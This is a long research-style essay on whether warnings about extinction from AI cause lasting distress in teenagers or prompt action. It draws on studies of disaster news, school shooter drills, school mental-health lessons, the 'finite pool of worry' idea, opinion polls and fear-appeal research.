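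Climate scientists also agree about the basic facts, which is why Hickman can call the fear rational. Experts disagree about the risk of extinction from AI, so a counsellor who called that fear either rational or irrational would be taking sides. This also makes it hard to apply Ojala's distinction between the two kinds of hope. Someone who feels better because she thinks climate change is exaggerated is denying well-established science. But LeCun thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely, and nobody can say yet whether taking comfort in that view is denial or good judgement.

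Ordinary people can also do more about climate change than about AI risk. Among the Americans, 73% said they were likely to vote for candidates with aggressive climate policies once they were eligible, and 68% said they were likely to reduce their own or their family's contribution to the problem. Only 9% planned to do nothing. A fifteen-year-old who is afraid of AI can write to a politician or join a campaign, but she has no obvious equivalent of eating less meat. If she stops using a chatbot, she won't noticeably change what the leading companies build.

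This difference may matter less than it seems, because people can have something to do about climate change without believing that it helps. In Gordon and colleagues' sample, 71.5% did not think their actions made any difference to climate change. Feeling responsible also has a drawback. In Helminen and colleagues' data, people who believed that their own actions contributed to climate change later lost slightly more sleep. Teenagers have little reason to blame themselves for the risk from AI, so they may at least avoid the guilt.

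About 60% of the participants in Lewandowski and colleagues' survey also said that climate change made them question, at least moderately, whether the work they put into their education would matter. This resembles the complaint that young people are giving up on the future because of AI. The survey did not establish how many of them worked less as a result. More than half of all participants were students at the time, so many were evidently still studying despite their doubts.

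The Australian results also suggest that how long a fear lasts may matter more than how strong it is at any one time. The persistently worried adolescents had been very worried about the climate since they were ten or eleven. Few of today's teenagers can have feared AI for that long, so if years of fear cause depression, surveys of teenagers about AI would not show it yet.

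## Does hearing about a danger cause lasting distress?

Surveys of worried teenagers can't show whether AI warnings harm them. Studies that compare people exposed to a disturbing subject with people exposed to much less of it, or none, give better evidence. Nobody appears to have run such a study on teenagers and AI warnings, but researchers have studied disaster news, school shooter drills, questions about suicide and lessons on mental health, with differing results. Asking pupils about suicide did not make them more suicidal, but some lessons meant to protect pupils' mental health left them reporting slightly more distress about a year later.

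### What frightens children at different ages

Joanne Cantor, an American communication researcher, is known for her work on fright reactions, the fear children feel at something on a screen, which can last after the programme ends. According to *Media News Engagement and Parent–Child Well-being during Regional Conflict*, she and a colleague, Wilson, concluded that children aged 3 to 5 often lack the mental skills to deal with what has scared them, while outside help can change how children aged 9 to 11 feel about it. The paper also cites evidence that children aged 6 to 8 may still be afraid months after intense coverage of terrorism, and that many get their information from the media and each other.

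Children's fears also change with age. According to *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?*, a review of research on horror films, children fear imaginary things most in preschool and realistic dangers most once they reach school age. When researchers asked children to draw what they feared, drawings of monsters and the like became less common between kindergarten and the age of 11 or 12, and drawings of injuries became more common. In another study in the review, 24% of children aged 7 to 8 had nightmares, compared with 13% of those aged 11 to 12, but these percentages represent only about ten and six children.

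If Cantor and the others are right, a six-year-old may be terrified by a film about killer robots but unaffected by a post on X about losing control of AI, because the post has no frightening images. A fifteen-year-old can follow the post's argument and can't dismiss the danger as make-believe. Extinction warnings are therefore more likely to frighten adolescents than young children, unless the young children notice that their parents are scared. Adolescents should also be better able to use an explanation.

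How news is presented also seems to matter. *Explaining Children's News Avoidance During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that children have fairly mild negative emotions after bad news on programmes made for them, such as the Dutch children's television news. It suggests that news they come across online, which isn't adapted for them, may upset them more. Most extinction warnings reach teenagers online and unadapted.

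### Watching the Boston bombing for six hours a day

After two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon in April 2013, the psychologists Holman, Garfin and Silver surveyed 4,675 adults in Boston, New York and the rest of the United States. People reported how many hours a day they had spent on coverage in the week after the bombing, counting television, radio, print, news sites and social media. *It matters what you see*, a later article by the team, reports that those who spent more hours had more symptoms of acute stress, which include intrusive memories and being constantly on edge. Spending six or more hours a day on coverage predicted these symptoms better than having been at the bombing, or in Boston that day.

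This result does not prove that news can traumatise people who were never in danger, although people often cite it as proof, because the viewers chose for themselves to watch six hours of coverage. Someone who was already frightened may have kept watching to find out whether the attacks were over, and people with time to watch that much news may also have been out of work, ill or alone.

Later studies have only partly dealt with this problem. *Media exposure predicts acute stress and probable acute stress disorder*, a study of the early coronavirus outbreak in China, took account of people's history of mental illness, recent misfortunes and earlier disasters, and still found that those who spent more time on pandemic news were more stressed. But a medical history doesn't capture how anxious someone felt that week. Robert, Stene and colleagues (2021), in *Media Exposure and Post-traumatic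 Stress Symptoms*, found a similar link among 1,760 people in France after the Paris attacks of November 2015. They recruited participants the following June, who then had to remember how much they had watched over three days seven months earlier. Those who still had symptoms may have remembered watching more.

One study had the opposite result. *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content* compared periods with more and less coverage of the Boston bombing, and people reported *less* distress about the bombing when there was more coverage. Comparing periods is useful because anxious people can choose how much they watch, but not how much the media publish. The result is weak because it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. If it is real, the explanation may be that distress depends on the emotional tone of the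 coverage, as the paper's title says, and the total amount of coverage counts a report about survivors running the next marathon the same as footage of the explosion.

The Boston figures are therefore a reason to worry about a teenager who spends hours every day on posts about AI doom, though they don't show that the posts are what upset her. They are much less relevant to someone who saw one post and moved on. They also describe how adults reacted to an event that had already happened and that people could watch on film.

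### Practising for a shooting

About 95% of US public schools hold active shooter drills, in which pupils rehearse what to do if a gunman enters the building. Like a lesson on AI risk, a drill makes pupils think about a catastrophe that will probably not happen to them. Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to find out how drills affect mental health. Their committee found only about two dozen studies, most of them weak (*School Active Shooter Drills*, 2025).

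In the only study with a control group, researchers randomly assigned 74 pupils in grades 4 to 6 either to a half-hour training and drill or to a comparison group. The pupils who did the drill felt no less safe at school afterwards. With so few pupils, though, the researchers could reliably detect only a fairly large effect.

Bigger studies surveyed thousands of pupils before and after drills, mainly in central New York. Pupils generally became more confident that they knew what to do, and in three of the four studies they also felt less safe at school. Yet in one of those three, with about 10,000 pupils, they were less afraid of being harmed at school and thought a shooting there was less likely. These results seem to conflict, possibly because different pupils answered before and after. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't match each pupil's answers. The questions may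 also have measured different things. A drill can remind a pupil that her school is not perfectly safe and still make the idea of an attack less frightening, because she now has a plan.

The most alarming result comes from the committee's one study of social media. Its researchers used software to look for signs of distress in almost 28 million posts connected with 114 schools, over the 90 days before and after a drill. The share of posts showing high stress or anxiety rose from 28% to 40% and the share showing depression rose from 12.5% to 17%, and both increases lasted for months.

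However, pupils may have written few of the posts. The researchers collected them from people who followed a school's Twitter account, gave a location in its district or wrote in a Reddit community linked to it. Many of the schools were elementary schools, so a good part of the distress may have been among parents and teachers. Volunteers at a group that campaigns against gun violence supplied the dates of the drills, and they may have remembered the worst ones best. American pupils also do these drills repeatedly, so the 90 days before one drill would often include another, and it is hard to see why distress should have been so much lower in that period.

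The National Academies called the evidence limited and mixed, but their committee was more definite about which kinds of drill to avoid. It concluded that three features are likely to harm pupils:

- simulations of an attack in which pupils take part
- very intense or realistic effects, such as the sound of gunfire
- deception, where pupils are led to think that the attack is real

It considered drills least likely to do harm when schools base them on discussion and clear steps, tell parents beforehand, give pupils time to talk afterwards and check on the vulnerable ones. These recommendations rest partly on professional opinion, since hardly any study compared one type of drill with another. They are still plausible, because hiding under a desk in the belief that a killer is in the corridor is much closer to the real event than talking about where to hide.

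Few teachers would simulate an AI takeover, so most lessons on AI risk would be more like the discussion than the simulation. A teacher could still come close to this kind of simulation, for instance by having pupils write farewell letters to their families as if it were 2030.

### Asking about suicide

Many adults fear that mentioning suicide to a troubled teenager will put the idea in her head. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* cites a 2015 survey in which 65% of research ethics committee members were concerned that suicide research might make participants more suicidal. The article says the available data overwhelmingly show the opposite, and that talking about suicide often reduces patients' distress. Most of its examples are not specific to adolescents.

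The best evidence on adolescents comes from a school experiment by Gould and colleagues, described in *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents*. They randomly chose which students would answer questions about suicide as part of a screening programme. Students who answered the questions were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts than those who did not. Among the students one would worry about most (those with depression, a substance problem or a past suicide attempt), those who had answered the questions were *less* distressed than those who had not.

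This is one of the few findings on this subject based on random assignment, and it contradicts the idea that painful topics are dangerous in themselves. But students learned nothing new from the questions, because everyone in a high school already knows that suicide exists. A depressed student may have been thinking about it for months, so she may feel relieved when someone finally asks. An extinction warning may be new to a teenager, and it comes from a stranger who won't ask how she is.

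The finding applies more directly to adults who want to know whether a teenager is already afraid of AI. A parent, doctor or pollster who asks her about it probably won't cause the fear, especially if the question is open and she can say she has never thought about it. Researchers therefore have little reason to keep leaving questions about extinction out of their surveys.

### Lessons that were supposed to help

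Schools have also tried to make pupils more resilient by teaching whole classes about mental health, including pupils who feel fine. Trials of these lessons are useful here because they are large and mostly randomised, and they test what happens when a kind, well-prepared adult talks to adolescents about distress.

*Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training* (Kuyken, Ball and colleagues, 2022) reports on the MYRIAD trial of mindfulness, a way of paying calm attention to one's thoughts and feelings. Researchers randomly assigned 85 British schools either to add ten mindfulness lessons or to continue their usual social and emotional teaching. The trial covered 8,376 pupils, most of them aged 11 to 14. After a year, the two groups' risk of depression differed by 0.005 standard deviations; researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. Pupils rated the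 lessons 4.7 out of 10 on average and hardly practised at home.

Pupils who had the mindfulness lessons did very slightly worse on five of 28 secondary outcomes. They reported more hyperactivity straight after the lessons and a year later, and more panic symptoms straight after the lessons. Most of these differences were gone at the final check. Jones, Ball and colleagues report in *Longer term impact of universal school-based mindfulness training* (2026) that the small negative effects had "washed out" by the second year, and that pupils in the larger of the trial's two groups of schools had slightly better wellbeing. But the pandemic had interrupted the trial, and fewer than half of the pupils in that group answered the final questionnaire.

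A second programme did more noticeable harm, at least for a while. *Investigating the efficacy of a Dialectical behaviour therapy-based universal intervention* (Harvey, White and colleagues, 2023) tested WISE Teens, eight lessons adapted from a therapy that teaches people to manage strong emotions. The study compared 563 pupils who took the lessons with 508 who had their normal classes, with an average age of 13 and a half. Straight after the course, the WISE Teens pupils had more symptoms of depression (by 0.22 standard deviations) and anxiety (by 0.28). Most differences had faded by the follow-up, but these pupils still described worse relationships with their parents. The researchers did not assign pupils at random, and the Prevention Services Clearinghouse, a US government service that grades such research, gave the study its lowest rating.

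The most worrying results come from AWARE, a trial paid for by the British government. *Effectiveness of school mental health awareness interventions* (Deighton, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 12,166 pupils aged 13 to 14 at 153 English schools. Some schools taught Youth Aware of Mental Health, five sessions built around role play. Others taught The Guide, six sessions that explain common mental disorders and where to find help. A third group of schools did nothing new.

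| | Youth Aware of Mental Health | The Guide |
|---|---|---|
| At 3 to 6 months | No overall effect on emotional difficulties | More knowledge, and more willingness to seek help |
| At 9 to 12 months | Emotional difficulties up by 0.08 standard deviations | Emotional difficulties up by 0.09, life satisfaction down by 0.08 |

If 18% of pupils would otherwise have scored above some cut-off for depression, and the lessons caused an increase of 0.08 for every pupil, about 20% would now be above it. Deighton and colleagues advised English schools not to use either course until researchers understand the risk better.

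### Are the pupils worse off, or just more aware?

In 2023, the psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed the prevalence inflation hypothesis, which suggests that efforts to raise awareness of mental health might increase the number of reported problems. *Clarifying the evidence and our position on universal school‐based mental health interventions* (Andrews and Foulkes, 2026) describes two ways this could happen. People may recognise real symptoms that they hadn't reported before, which would be a good thing. Or they may start to interpret mild, ordinary distress as a symptom of illness. A girl who is nervous before a presentation may conclude that she has an anxiety disorder and stay at home, so she doesn't find out that she could have coped.

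Deighton and colleagues could not tell whether their pupils had become more distressed or better at noticing distress. The fall in life satisfaction after The Guide is slightly easier to explain if some pupils felt worse, since they could judge whether their lives were going well without knowing any symptoms. But a pupil who has decided that she is ill may also think her life is going less well.

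Bonell, Rose‐Clarke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Avoiding erroneous decisions* that the hypothesis rests on weak evidence and may lead schools to drop programmes that help. They say MYRIAD can't test the hypothesis, because mindfulness lessons don't aim to teach pupils about mental illness. They add that the pupils who did worse in that trial were mainly those already at risk, whereas the hypothesis is about pupils who started out well. They accept that the hypothesis is plausible for lessons that raise awareness, and that AWARE offers some support for it. (Two of these critics, Deighton and Kuyken, led AWARE and MYRIAD.) Andrews and Foulkes reply that they never called the lessons definitely harmful or objected to every kind of programme, and that the hypothesis still needs testing.

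The two sides also disagree about how often such lessons backfire. In a review by Foulkes, Andrews and others, about 9% of group programmes had at least one negative effect, rising to a third among the high-quality studies. Bonell and colleagues think chance could produce this many. This is plausible, because a trial that measured 28 unrelated outcomes would have about an even chance of finding at least one harm that wasn't there. Chance is a less convincing explanation for MYRIAD, because it should produce false benefits as often as false harms, and every significant difference between pupils in the first year showed those given mindfulness lessons doing worse. However, the outcomes overlap, so a few anxious classes could have affected several of them.

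There is some evidence against the broader idea that people have simply become more willing to report problems. *Is the self-reporting of mental health problems sensitive to public stigma* compared English regions between 2009 and 2019 and found no sign that falling stigma explained the growing number of adults who reported a mental disorder. That study covered stigma among adults, so it doesn't show how awareness lessons affect teenagers. Foulkes, Holst and Andrews (2026), in *Potential harm from universal school-based mental health interventions*, say that researchers still don't know which pupils are most at risk of harm or why.

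A lesson on AI risk would ask pupils to think about technology and politics instead of their own moods, so prevalence inflation is not an obvious reason to expect harm from it. The hypothesis may apply better to public claims that AI warnings make teenagers ill. If a boy sleeps badly after reading Coxon's post and has also read that such warnings are making high school students depressed, he may decide that one bad night is the start of a disorder. People who complain about the harm could then be adding to it, though no one has tested this either.

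### One warning, a daily habit or a lesson

These studies suggest several factors that may affect how harmful exposure to a frightening subject is, but the evidence for them is uneven. For dose and repetition, it comes mostly from surveys of adults who chose how much news to watch, and for vividness and realism, mostly from expert judgement about drills. MYRIAD and the research on drills provide some evidence that prior vulnerability matters, although the most vulnerable students in the suicide screening did better than expected. Cantor and the National Academies both recommend support from an adult, but WISE Teens and AWARE show that planned lessons led by an adult do not guarantee protection from harm.

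| | Reading one extinction warning | Following such content daily | Discussing it in class |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dose and repetition** | Low | High | Low, unless the teacher keeps returning to it |
| **Vividness and realism** | Usually low, since most warnings are text | Varies, and can be high in videos | The teacher decides |
| **Prior vulnerability** | Any reader may be vulnerable, and the writer can't know | Anxious teenagers may be likelier to do it | Some pupils will be vulnerable, and the school may know which |
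| **Adult support** | Often none | Often none | Present, but of uncertain quality |

For most teenagers, reading a single warning is unlikely to cause lasting distress. It takes a few minutes, contains little that is graphic and involves no rehearsal. *The Day After* was far more vivid and shook many of its viewers, but there is no clear evidence that it caused lasting harm. A teenager who already has an anxiety disorder may react differently.

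Following extinction content every day is the most worrying of the three, because it involves heavy exposure with little support and probably attracts teenagers who are already anxious. Social media companies make the problem worse if their systems show a frightened teenager more of this content because she pays attention to it. A parent can act without knowing whether the posts caused the anxiety, since a girl who spends four hours a night on them is losing sleep either way.

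A class discussion has the most safeguards, and a teacher can leave out whatever made the worst drills harmful. But the trials show that a well-meant lesson from a trained teacher can still have a small negative effect, which may take time to appear. In AWARE, pupils who took Youth Aware of Mental Health seemed no worse at 3 to 6 months but were worse at 9 to 12 months. A randomised trial of lessons on AI risk could therefore miss a similar harm if it stopped after six months. The researchers would need to question pupils again after about a year, before the comparison schools teach the lesson.

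## Do catastrophic messages about AI gain attention and lead to action?

People who issue extinction warnings want others to notice the danger and help reduce it. Some distress may be justified if the warnings achieve that, but otherwise they frighten people for nothing. Experiments suggest that such warnings make adults slightly more concerned about extinction from AI without making them less concerned about its present harms. It is much less clear that the warnings lead anyone to act, and research on other dangers suggests that a frightening message works better when it also tells people what they can do.

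### The claim that extinction talk is a distraction

In 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article written in reply, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." The UK House of Lords took a similar view, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It thought that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated, though it did not rule out a catastrophe, and that they must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation.

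Worrying about extinction could distract people from deepfakes by leaving them less concern for the issue. Extinction risk could also distract institutions such as parliaments and research funders, even if no individual cares less about deepfakes.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk make people less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like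 the New York Times. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how big the impact would be.

The table shows how the ratings of people who read the extinction headlines differed from those of the control group.

| What participants rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
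| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*Not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

Only one of the numbers in the last three rows is negative, whereas all of them should be if extinction stories crowded out other concerns. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction expected present harms to have a somewhat smaller impact, but this result narrowly missed significance after the adjustment and did not reappear in the larger third study. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said cautiously that talk of distant dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

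The effect on fear of extinction itself was modest, a rise of 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point. When Study 3 used a ten-point scale for the same question, the rise was not significant after the adjustment.

Ratings also have a weakness as a test of distraction, because participants don't have to choose between dangers. They can give every danger a 9, whereas someone with ten minutes to read the news has to leave something out. Participants in Study 3 rated the impact of existential harms about as high as that of present ones, which is strange if they were thinking of the death of everyone on Earth. They may have used the top of the scale for anything that sounded bad. The experiments make it unlikely that reading about extinction stops people caring about present harms, but they don't show what people would choose to read or talk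 about the next day.

### Could institutions be distracted even if people aren't?

Extinction warnings could change how a government uses its limited days for passing laws, or how a research funder spends its fixed budget, without changing anyone's opinion of deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could not detect such an effect.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out this version of the argument step by step. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

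- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate discussions of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It helps AI companies steer public debate towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI instead of the AI that people use now.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it has happened, whether such talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

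Swoboda and colleagues think the argument that warnings of catastrophe distract from current harms mostly fails to establish cause. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than warnings of doom do. Executives have also dominated policy debates in other industries, including tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data may be a good way to reduce discrimination but do nothing to prevent a loss of control. Still, they conclude that the claim of distraction is largely unsupported.

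Swoboda and colleagues' examples show that present harms still got attention, but not how much they would have got if nobody had mentioned extinction. A parliament that passed three laws on deepfakes might otherwise have passed five. The examples also come from 2023 and 2024, before the warnings of September 2026, and one of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development. Still, it is up to the people who say that extinction talk distracts institutions to show that it does, and they have produced little evidence.

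The argument may apply better to schools than to parliaments. If a school has only one hour a term for AI, a lesson on extinction replaces a lesson on deepfakes, which pupils are more likely to need help with soon. Schools therefore have reason to plan that hour carefully, but the lack of time doesn't show that teenagers who hear about extinction will stop caring about jobs and schoolwork, the concerns they raise most often.

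### Is worry a limited resource?

The idea that one fear pushes out another has a longer history in environmental research. In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so becoming more worried about one threat makes them worry less about others. If she was right, extinction warnings would reduce concern about AI's other harms, and a teenager already worried about exams and a sick parent would worry little about extinction or those other harms.

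Some early studies supported her. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews research in which concern about climate change fell in the United Kingdom and the United States during the economic crisis that began in 2008. In Japan, people who became more worried about some threats after the 2011 earthquake and nuclear disaster became less worried about others.

The coronavirus pandemic was a bigger test, because it gave almost everyone something new to worry about. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into the UK's lockdown. On three of four questions, respondents thought climate change was as serious as before. On the fourth, about how serious it was for them and their families, the average fell by only 0.10 on a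 five-point scale. Yet people talked about the climate much less, with the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" falling from 0.145% to 0.064%.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. When people paid more attention to the pandemic and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. The team, which included Weber herself, concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

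In Ukraine, a much worse crisis was associated with *more* concern about the climate. Błaszczyk and Dyczek analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 adults from autumn 2023, about a year and a half after the Russian invasion. Among those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly worried about extreme weather, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. The difference remained after they adjusted for age, sex and region. But the study was cross-sectional, and some people may choose the strongest answer to any question. Losing a home to shelling may also make it easier to imagine losing one to a flood.

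Although some recent results contradict Weber, others don't. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe a large experiment in which Europeans were less supportive of climate policies after researchers mentioned the pandemic or Russian aggression. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites evidence that pressing daily concerns may lessen young people's climate anxiety, especially if they face serious hardship. Escalona similarly noticed in the 1960s that poor children in New York mentioned nuclear war less often than richer children did.

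Attention may affect how much people worry about a risk even if their capacity for worry is not limited. Leaf Van Boven, a psychologist at the University of Colorado Boulder, and his colleagues found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even for a moment, can make it seem more frightening and more worth addressing. The risk seems less dangerous when people aren't paying attention to it (CU Boulder, 2020). A viral warning about AI might therefore make extinction seem alarming for a week, until other news replaces it. That would be reassuring for the average teenager's mood but discouraging for campaigners. This would not apply to a teenager whose social media feed keeps bringing the subject back.

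### Thinking extinction is likely, and voting on something else

Campaigners need people to care enough about a danger to put it ahead of other things. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% of all voters polled called extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

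That leaves about 2% of voters, or roughly 60 people in the sample, who thought extinction likely and also treated AI as a top issue. They make up about 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely, compared with 5% or 6% among the other voters. Rounding makes both percentages approximate, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have almost no bearing on whether a voter makes AI a priority. Most of the voters who did make it a priority did not think extinction was likely.

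The poll's headline, that these voters "don't care", goes too far. Each voter could choose only two issues, and a woman who can't pay her rent may reasonably choose the cost of living even if she is frightened of AI. Some may also have seen no point in prioritizing AI if no candidate was offering to do anything about it. Others may have agreed that extinction was "likely" without much thought. Jain's own explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it affecting their lives. He points out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two where AI has already had the most effect.

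Whatever the reason, the result suggests that many people can believe a terrible forecast and carry on much as before. Some teenagers who say AI may end humanity may therefore not be suffering from the thought. The poll covered only adults, but the third of final-year students who expected annihilation in 1982 also led normal lives.

### An evening at Harvard

A longer and more persuasive presentation might do more than a headline, which takes seconds to read. There is one small study of such an event. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then discussed the argument for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before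 and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

Of about 180 people who came, 89 answered both times. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up one range. The average rose by about six percentage points. Most people (54 of the 89) did not change their answer, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

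Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The people who knew only a little also gained the most confidence in their estimates. Most teenagers are probably closer to that group than to the experts, so a single persuasive speaker might influence a school class more than he would a room of specialists.

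The results are weak evidence about the general public. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and they already put the risk at 50%, compared with 5% for the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey. (Kestin and Soares asked their audience to assume that AI companies would develop the technology largely unimpeded. The survey did not ask researchers to assume this.) Some people in the audience may have raised their answers because they knew what the speaker hoped to hear. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group and did not check whether the change lasted until the following week. Only four of the 89 respondents were undergraduates.

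In Soares' audience, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates that Kestin and Soares cite, only about 40% agreed with the same statement. Nobody asked Soares' audience whether they intended to do anything or how they felt afterwards.

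### What adults told pollsters after September

The warnings of September 2026 reached far more people than any talk could. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of American adults were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned. Quinnipiac did not report earlier results for this question, so it is unclear whether the warnings raised these numbers.

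On one question that does allow a comparison, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. A month of headlines about human extinction seems to have hardly changed how people expected AI to affect their daily lives.

Over a longer period, concern about extinction has grown, but only among some Americans. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest poll, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same AI progress and public warnings, so the warnings can't have affected everyone equally. Perhaps conservatives heard fewer of them, or trusted the people issuing them less. President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down may also have influenced his supporters.

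The polls give little support to the fear that catastrophic messages distract people from other concerns about AI. Even in the month of Coxon's post, 52% of people in a Quinnipiac poll were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting the workforce. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a Gallup poll, published in mid-September, in which 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier.

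Americans also told pollsters they wanted action on AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given four options, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found a preference for slowing AI down over stopping it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that in late October, over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

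But voters can support a safety standard in a survey without acting on it. The Argument found in June that few voters made AI a priority. Shortly before the midterm elections on 3 November, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that voters ranked the economy and living costs well ahead of AI among their concerns, so the June finding probably still held after the most widely seen extinction warning yet.

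### How fear is supposed to lead to action

A fear appeal is a message meant to change people's behaviour by describing a threat. Health campaigners have used them for decades against smoking, drunk driving and unsafe sex. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model, which has become the best-known account of why some fear appeals work and others fail. She argued that people who receive such a message make two appraisals.

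1. They judge the threat. How bad would it be, and could it happen to me? If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message and the process stops there.
2. If they are frightened, they judge the response. Would the recommended action work, and am I able to do it? Witte called the combination of these beliefs efficacy.

People's responses depend on how the perceived threat compares with their perceived efficacy. When both are high, people try to control the danger, so a smoker who fears lung cancer and believes he can quit will try to. When the threat is high but efficacy is low, they try to control their fear instead. The same smoker, after failing to quit four times, may throw the leaflet away, tell himself that his grandfather smoked until he was 90, or decide that the health department is trying to manipulate him.

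Coxon's post presents about as large a threat as any message could. It concerns everyone, including the reader, and it gives a date. But it offers an ordinary reader very few effective ways to respond. A fifteen-year-old who reads it learns that the experts building AI are afraid but are continuing to build it. If Witte was right, the teenager is likely to decide that the threat is exaggerated, or to avoid the subject. Steyaert made much the same prediction about viewers of *The Day After* several years before Witte published her model.

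LeCun complained in 2023 that people who hear prophecies of doom believe there is no solution and give up. This also resembles the combination of high threat and low efficacy, but Witte's model predicts that such people will find a way to stop being afraid, not that they will become depressed. A teenager who shrugs off an extinction warning may be successfully protecting her mood. In that case the warning has failed to make her act, but it has not harmed her. LeCun's claim would be true only of people who cannot stop thinking about the threat and see nothing they can do about it.

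Efficacy somewhat resembles Ojala's constructive hope, the confidence that people can limit a danger if they act together. But the response in Witte's model is usually something one person can do for herself. No one can protect herself from extinction on her own, so for AI the question is mostly whether governments and companies can solve the problem and whether individuals can influence them.

### Do fear appeals work?

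*Appealing to Fear*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined the results of 127 articles on fear appeals, covering 27,372 people. On average, people who received a fear appeal scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour than those in comparison groups. This is a fairly small effect, meaning that the average person who received the frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group.

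Fear appeals that included advice on how to respond worked about twice as well as those that didn't (0.43 against 0.21 standard deviations). They also worked better when the recommended action was something people do once, such as going for a screening test, than when it was a lasting change of habits.

These results support Witte's advice more than her theory. She expected frightening messages without efficacy to fail or even backfire, but they still had a small positive effect on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Campaigners who warn about AI could take some encouragement from this, but much of the research concerns health, where people can do something to protect themselves. A fear appeal could also persuade people and still leave them miserable. The meta-analysis was about persuasion, not mental health, so it can't show that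 frightening messages are harmless.

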